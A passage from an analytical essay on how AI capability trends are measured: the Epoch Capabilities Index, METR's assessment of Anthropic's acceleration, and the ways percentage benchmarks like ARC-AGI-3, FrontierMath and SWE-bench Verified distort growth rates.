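| GPT-4 at the bottom of its range | 8.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 at the top of its range | 11.8 | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| Starting from GPT-3.5 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

Lowering GPT-4's score has little effect, because a later version of GPT-4 then sets the record. Raising it removes the next four records, including Gemini 1.5 Pro's in May 2024, and the acceleration becomes a slowdown. That row is an extreme case, and a real error in GPT-4's score would probably come with similar errors in its neighbours' scores. But a trend through record-setting models is much more sensitive to a score that is too high than to one that is too low. Epoch AI's resampling doesn't seem to account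 for this, since it draws different sets of models without changing their scores.

The last row leaves out the three models before GPT-3.5. Growth after the break hardly changes, but the ratio doubles. So "about 15 points a year since April 2024" is a safer summary than "almost twice as fast as before", although most reasonable versions show some acceleration. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion when it compared eight curves, as the previous section described.

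### How soon a doubling would show

The index could also help detect a future acceleration soon after it begins. When Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark data in which the pace suddenly doubled, they could reliably detect the change within two to three months.

An acceleration would probably take longer to detect in real data than in the simulations. If growth went from 15.5 points a year to 31, the index would be about 4 points above its old trend after three months. One leading model's score can easily be wrong by that much, so the test needs several new frontier models. After o1 in December 2024, no model set a record for almost four months. Dating a break is also slow. Twenty months after the April 2024 break, the 90% range for its date was still 17 months wide. Ho and colleagues note that their simulations have a single sharp break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

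### Old scores move

Epoch AI refits the whole index each time it adds models or benchmarks, so the scores of older models can change. The two editions of the data below are from autumn 2025 and December 2025.

| | Earlier edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 125.8 |
| o1 (high) | 140.7 | 142.3 |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | 150.0 |
| Growth a year, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
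| Growth a year, o3 to GPT-5 | 17.4 | 10.5 |

Even the anchor changed, because a score of 150 is assigned to GPT-5 at medium reasoning in the earlier edition and at high reasoning in the later one. "Medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

Growth over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is almost the same in both editions. Over the four months from o3 to GPT-5, growth is 40% lower in the newer edition, because o3's score is 2.5 points higher there. A writer who takes o3's score from an old chart and GPT-5's from a new one would get a third figure, 18.6 points a year.

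Gemini 3 Pro led the December edition at 154.0, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 152.9 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Their ranges overlap so much that the order could easily change in the next refit.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

METR calls Anthropic's version of the index AECI. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link those benchmarks to Epoch AI's, so a score of 150 on one index doesn't correspond to 150 on the other.

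To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its models' scores and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This ratio is a sensible summary because it doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero and unit. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's assessment gave a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express identifies three unreleased models in the assessment, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

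Those models have a lot of influence because the later line covers only a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a discussion of METR's chart, gives the later slope as 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. Raising the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9 then takes only about 3 extra points by the end of the year. The two ratios don't really conflict, since 1.7 is well inside METR's 95% range.

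Adding unreleased models is reasonable when measuring how fast Anthropic is progressing, but their dates need to be comparable with those of the public models. If public models were dated from their release and internal ones from the end of training, the internal ones would appear too early. A two-month gap between training and release would by itself put them 2.5 points above an unchanged trend of 15 points a year.

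METR also tried other ways of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

| METR's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | about 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

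METR says the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. By contrast, *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate AECI. Constant inflation wouldn't affect the slope ratio, but inflation that grew after October 2025 would.

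### A faster trend, a jump or a late arrival

The ratio of 1.9 is based on the assumption that growth changed once and then stayed faster. Mythos Preview might instead have been a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that data from the public models alone could support a jump with no change in pace, but that data from the unreleased models rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) dprkay agrees that a jump alone is ruled out, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data well.

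The three versions lead to different forecasts. If the earlier slope was 15 points a year, forecast growth for next year is 15 points with a jump alone, about 25 with a jump and a steeper slope, and 29 with METR's ratio.

A more serious challenge, about the cause of the acceleration, comes from a comment on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. The comment argues that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. OpenAI sped up with its first reasoning models and then led the field, so its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company therefore roughly doubled its pace once, and the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as it was in 2023. Anthropic's speed-up could just be the result of large-scale training in reasoning, which it adopted a year after OpenAI.

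Epoch AI's December 2025 scores support the first part of this. OpenAI's best score rose by 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 15 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose by 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Each rate is calculated from only two models, but the contrast is large.

METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about that figure. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but accepts that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the ratio too high, just as a low starting slope does for Epoch AI. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's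 staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

The slope ratio doesn't show why the slope changed. A late switch to reasoning would probably change the slope once and then leave a straight line, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep bending the line upwards. A year of scores is too short to distinguish the two causes. METR had better evidence than the scores, but outsiders can't see most of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says publishing the details would help others speed up too.

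Rounding the ratio has also caused problems. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's public report in August put the research speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The error ranges are too wide to show which side of 2 the true figure is on, so it is more important for a public statement to give the range than the threshold.

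### Does a point have a fixed size?

All of these ratios assume that a point represents as much progress in 2022 as in 2025. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* that this assumption has no basis. Rates of change and curvature are meaningful when measured in units with consistent intervals, such as seconds and metres, but capability has no such unit. He describes the index and METR's time horizons as essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and thinks that neither really measures AI capability.

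Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't change the ratio of two slopes, but stretching only part of the scale does. Epoch AI's two lines meet at about 129 points. Stretching the scale below 129 by a factor of 1.85 would preserve every model's rank, but growth would then be a steady 15.5 points a year, with no acceleration.

On this stretched scale, a benchmark with useful scores on both sides of 129 would no longer follow a smooth S-curve, which counts against the stretch. A benchmark that only separates models on one side wouldn't be affected, because its own slope, α, could absorb the stretch. The three maths benchmarks mentioned earlier mostly separate models on one side. Epoch AI lists no GSM8K score for any model above 127, while models below 129 score at most 10% on the contest papers and almost nothing on FrontierMath. Some of the index's dozens of other benchmarks must connect the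 two halves better. Still, the size of an early point relative to a late one depends on those connecting benchmarks and on the assumed S-curve, so Lewis's objection is a serious one for comparisons across several years. It matters less when comparing last year with this year, because many of the same benchmarks are still informative.

Epoch AI notes that METR's horizons also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration if the index and the horizons measure much the same thing, because they can then share a flaw, such as a reliance on tasks that a computer can mark. Anthropic's index has the same problem. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that it correlates quite well with METR's results, which would make sense if it also relies heavily on coding tasks.

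Ho and colleagues defend the index on practical grounds. They agree that a single number can't fully describe a model, but they chose the simplest approach to see whether it would work. The index uses existing results, gives a plausible ranking, and predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. Its errors are also informative, showing that Claude models do better than predicted on coding and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A meaningless scale wouldn't predict scores this well, but good predictions don't prove that each point represents an equal gain in capability.

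### Converting points to hours

Ho and colleagues also tested the index against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of METR's models, and used the rest to check it. Ability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. On their scale, the horizon in minutes is

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

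| Model | Ability, C | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188, which is about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's scale. Growth of 8.3 points a year therefore means a doubling every 196 days, and growth of 15.5 points a year means one every 106 days. These are very close to METR's doubling times on its original tasks, which are 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024. But METR's horizons went into the formula, so the match is partly built in.

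The conversion is also less exact than those figures suggest. If it were exact, the horizons and the index would have sped up by the same ratio on the same date, but Epoch AI found that the horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024 and the index by 85% that April. The conversion also magnifies errors. Gemini 3 Pro's range of 151.5 to 158.4 points becomes roughly 4 to 11 hours, before counting any error in the formula.

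Extrapolating adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues use a trend of 0.55 units a year to project a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They describe this trend as a doubling about every five months, but their formula gives about four months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to using the index this way at all. He compares such projections with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than the projections imply. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated METR trend. A horizon calculated from index points predicts how a model would do on METR's tasks, which are tidier than most work.

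## Benchmarks scored as percentages

Most of the benchmarks used in the Epoch Capabilities Index are scored from 0 to 100%, so their scores can't keep doubling. A model that scores 30% can double its score to 60%, but doubling it again would exceed 100%.

Growth in a percentage score slows long before the score reaches 100%, even if ability rises steadily. Suppose a model solves every task below some level of difficulty. Its score is then the share of tasks below that level. If most tasks are moderately difficult, a steady rise in ability lets the model solve a few more tasks at first, then many more, then a few more again.

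The usual model of this is the logistic curve behind Epoch AI's index, in which the log-odds of the score p rise in a straight line over time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + k × time

As with any S-curve, the score's proportional growth rate then falls as the score rises, and at a score of 90% it is a tenth of k. An analyst who reports yearly percentage growth will therefore see a slowdown on every successful benchmark, regardless of how ability changes.

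### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. At the March release, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's *Results* dates GPT-6 Astra's entry to 2 September.

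The table counts from 25 March, so the first step took 121 days and the second 40.

| Summary | First step | Second step | Pace, first step | Pace, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of scores | 60 | 2.1 | Doubling in 20 days | Doubling in 38 days |
| Percentage points | 29.7 | 32.5 | 7.5 a month | 25 a month |
| Log-odds | 4.45 | 1.36 | 1.12 a month | 1.03 a month |
| Shortfall from 100% | Down 30% | Down 47% | Halving in 237 days | Halving in 44 days |

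So progress halved its pace, tripled it, barely changed it or sped up fivefold. All four are correct.

The ratio of the new score to the old is the same for a rise from 1% to 2% as for one from 50% to 100%. It is a sensible measure near zero, where a model goes from almost never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, but a score can't keep doubling, and doubling every 20 days from 30.16% would have taken it past 100% by the end of August. Percentage points give every task equal value, which suits someone who wants to know how much of the benchmark's work a model can do. The share of tasks the model fails matters most to someone who has to fix its mistakes, because a rise from 98% to 99% halves that person's work.

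The change in log-odds is the rise in the log of the score plus the fall in the log of the shortfall, which here is 4.10 + 0.35 for the first step and 0.73 + 0.63 for the second. Log-odds behave like the ratio near zero and like the shortfall near 100%. Counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign of the result.

That makes log-odds the best default of the four, but they rise linearly with ability only if task difficulties follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. If the difficulties were spread evenly, percentage points would rise linearly instead, and log-odds would show a false acceleration near the top.

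### What the score counts

Log-odds have a clear meaning when each task is either passed or failed. ARC-AGI-3 works differently. If a typical human completes a level in h moves and the model needs a moves, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15.

Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many moves as the human would score 25%. If it finished the same levels in half as many moves, it would score 100%.

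Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, takes the model's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 to mean that it solves fewer than 1 in 10 games. A model would also score 7.8% if it solved every game but took about 3.6 times as many moves as humans. Alberto's reading is probably closer to the truth, because ARC Prize finds that the leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. A score of 100% is also well above that of the average human tester, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates at 48% on the public games.

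The starting score is also uncertain. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%, and that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. By April, Opus 4.6's score was 0.50%. ARC Prize had meanwhile changed the human standard from the second-best of ten players to a mid-ranked one, which makes high scores easier to get. That change can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%.

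Starting from 0.37% would change the first ratio from 60 to 82 and the log-odds step from 4.45 to 4.76, but would barely change the gain in percentage points. Grok-4.20 went from 0.00% to 0.10%, which is an infinite improvement on both the ratio and log-odds scales. Neither scale is much use for scores this low unless the test has very many tasks.

### Newer scores on the same harness

A later score gives a rough test of the four summaries. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news article, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize dates that model's entry to 9 November, 68 days after Astra's.

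| Summary extrapolated from the second step | Forecast for 9 November |
|---|---|
| Ratio | 218% |
| Percentage points | 118% |
| Log-odds | 94% |
| Shortfall | 87% |
| Reported score | 81.2% |

Two of the forecasts are impossible and the other two are too high. From September to November, log-odds rose by only 0.42 a month, less than half the earlier pace. Growth in the other three measures slowed as well, so the choice of scale can't be the cause. But the evidence for the slowdown comes from one model and one news report, and covers only six or ten weeks.

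### One model, two harnesses

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran it on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
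|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 3.7 to the log-odds, as much as the series gained in more than three months of new models. A growth rate calculated from a first score on one harness and a last score on the other therefore mostly measures the effect of the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and that The Next Web did so too. In log-odds, the gain from Sol to Astra in that comparison is three times the gain on the Standard harness.

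The mistake is easy to make from ARC Prize's own list of results, which shows 30.16% for Opus 5 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 72.44% appears between the September and November entries, with no label for the harness that produced it.

No fixed correction can convert scores from one harness to the other. When OpenAI turned on similar settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9 or a log-odds gain of 1.4. For Astra at maximum effort, the factor is 1.6 and the log-odds gain is 3.7, although on a different set of games.

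ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every company's models, and OpenAI defends its own settings as the ones people actually use. Both are reasonable because they answer different questions. However, the Standard harness may not always have been equally fair to every company. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface with fewer features. If it had, an OpenAI score could be too low relative to an Anthropic one. This could affect the step from Opus 5 to Astra, which compares an Anthropic model with an OpenAI one.

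Differences in effort and spending also make the scores harder to compare. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort, because it had little time, but Astra's 62.7% is from maximum effort. Using Astra's 54.8% at high effort lowers the second step to 1.03 in log-odds, or 0.79 a month, so the nearly steady pace becomes a slowdown of about 30%. Two companies' "high" settings needn't be equivalent, though, so this isn't clearly the better comparison. Around the start of June, ARC Prize gave its testing limit as $10,000 in the thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, but every Astra run in the table cost more than that. ARC Prize had also just changed the default prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry context forward, so the step from March to July includes a change of prompt.

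### FrontierMath and a corrected answer key

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated.

| Summary | July 2025 to May 2026 | May to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
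| Ratio of scores | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Percentage points | 43 | 50 |
| Log-odds | 2.86 | 3.79 |
| Log-odds a month | 0.29 | 0.95 |

Log-odds rose at a nearly steady pace on ARC-AGI-3, but here the pace more than triples. However, Epoch AI released a corrected edition in June, between the second and third scores, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

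Errors in the answer key cause correct solutions to count as failures, which lowers the score. If a fifth of the old problems had been impossible to pass for this reason, a score of 48% on all the problems would have been 60% on the valid ones. The next table adjusts both older scores this way.

| Old problems with no reachable answer | Adjusted score, July 2025 | Adjusted score, May 2026 | How much log-odds sped up |
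|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 48% | 3.3 times |
| 20% | 6% | 60% | 2.7 times |
| 42% | 9% | 83% | 1.4 times |

The last row is an extreme case, because the 42% covers every tier and a problem with an error may still be solvable. Even so, the corrections could account for much of the apparent acceleration. Scoring the older models again on the new edition, and calculating growth only from those scores, would remove this effect.

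On a small test, each problem also has a large effect on the log-odds near the ceiling. On 43 problems, going from 21 right answers to 22 adds 0.09 to the log-odds, going from 41 to 42 adds 0.72, and getting all 43 right makes them infinite. Likewise, on ARC-AGI-3, Astra's scores of 98.6% and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter differ by only 1.3 percentage points but by 2.7 in log-odds, and the higher score is from the lower effort setting. By 17 November GPT-6.2 had 100.00%, so no later model can show any growth.

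### Label errors near the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bugs and feature requests, and a program runs tests on each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

It would be wrong to conclude that 59% of the benchmark is faulty, since OpenAI deliberately looked where models failed. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole set. If a model could pass none of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Here is what that ceiling does to a model that halves its failures on the sound tasks:

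| | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks only | 90% | 95% | 0.75 |
| Whole benchmark | 75.2% | 79.4% | 0.24 |

The reported score makes progress look a third as fast as it was. When the ceiling a is known, replacing the log-odds with ln(p / (a − p)) removes the distortion. The ceiling is rarely known, and 83.6% is only a rough estimate here, because some of the flawed tests may accept certain correct solutions and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may have more flaws.

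Contamination, by contrast, can raise scores. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the original programmer's fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct fix, so a score well above the ceiling set by such tests may reflect memorisation rather than skill. The last few points on such a benchmark are therefore the hardest to interpret, even though log-odds and the shortfall both give them the most weight. The same applies to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor that OpenAI also audited in 2026.

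### Time to saturation

Another way to summarise a benchmark is to report how long it lasted before scores reached a threshold, which is 90% in the table. This is easy to understand and avoids the choice between ratios, percentage points and log-odds.

| Benchmark | Launch | Over 90% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | By June 2026 | Under 7 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By July 2026 | 16 months at most |
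| ARC-AGI-2, prize competition | March 2025 | Late 2026 | About 20 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | By September 2026 | 14 months at most |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | March 2026 | Not by early December | Over 8 months |

The times for the three ARC tests (7 years, 16 months and 5 months) don't establish that progress is speeding up enormously, because the last figure is either 5 months or still unknown, depending only on the harness. On the easier public games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% from 29 July, four months after launch and five days after Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the private games. The competition row shows a longer time than the row above it because entrants had tight limits on computing power.

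The time also depends on the starting score. If the log-odds rise by a steady 1.1 a month, going from 0.5% to 95% takes seven and a half months, and going from 5% to 95% takes less than five and a half. Benchmark designers control the starting score by choosing the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the ARC tasks as hard for AI but easy for humans, and a benchmark that the best models could already pass would attract little interest. New benchmarks therefore start with low scores, whatever AI can do on other tasks.

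Choosing tasks that models fail can make scores rise even when the models haven't improved. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate tasks, and the authors keep only the 800 or so that it fails. The model's initial score on the finished benchmark is 0%, but it would score about 20% if the authors ran it again. This effect is probably small for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize screened its games mainly with human players and random moves. It could be large for a test whose authors filter tasks with the latest chatbot.

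A score near zero can't show whether ability is rising, so a long period of low scores doesn't mean progress was slow. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. The seven years therefore include a long period in which the test measured very little. The successors to ARC-AGI-1 came out when models were already close to the point where scores start to rise quickly.

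Companies can also shorten a benchmark's life by training for it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that this happened to the first two ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a puzzle by the colours ARC uses for them, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its colours. A company can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the results. This raises the score quickly, but the model's other abilities may not improve as fast.

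The average time models take to saturate benchmarks can also mislead, because it leaves out benchmarks they haven't saturated yet. Medical studies have the same problem with patients who outlive the study. Suppose that, every year, half of new benchmarks take 6 months to saturate and half take 36. Of the benchmarks launched a year ago, models have saturated only the faster half, so the average is 6 months. Of those launched four years ago, models have saturated all, so the average is 21 months. Time to saturation would appear to have fallen by more than two-thirds, even though it hadn't changed. A fairer summary is the share of all benchmarks launched in a given year, saturated or not, that models saturated within 12 months. In this example, that share is 50% for every year.
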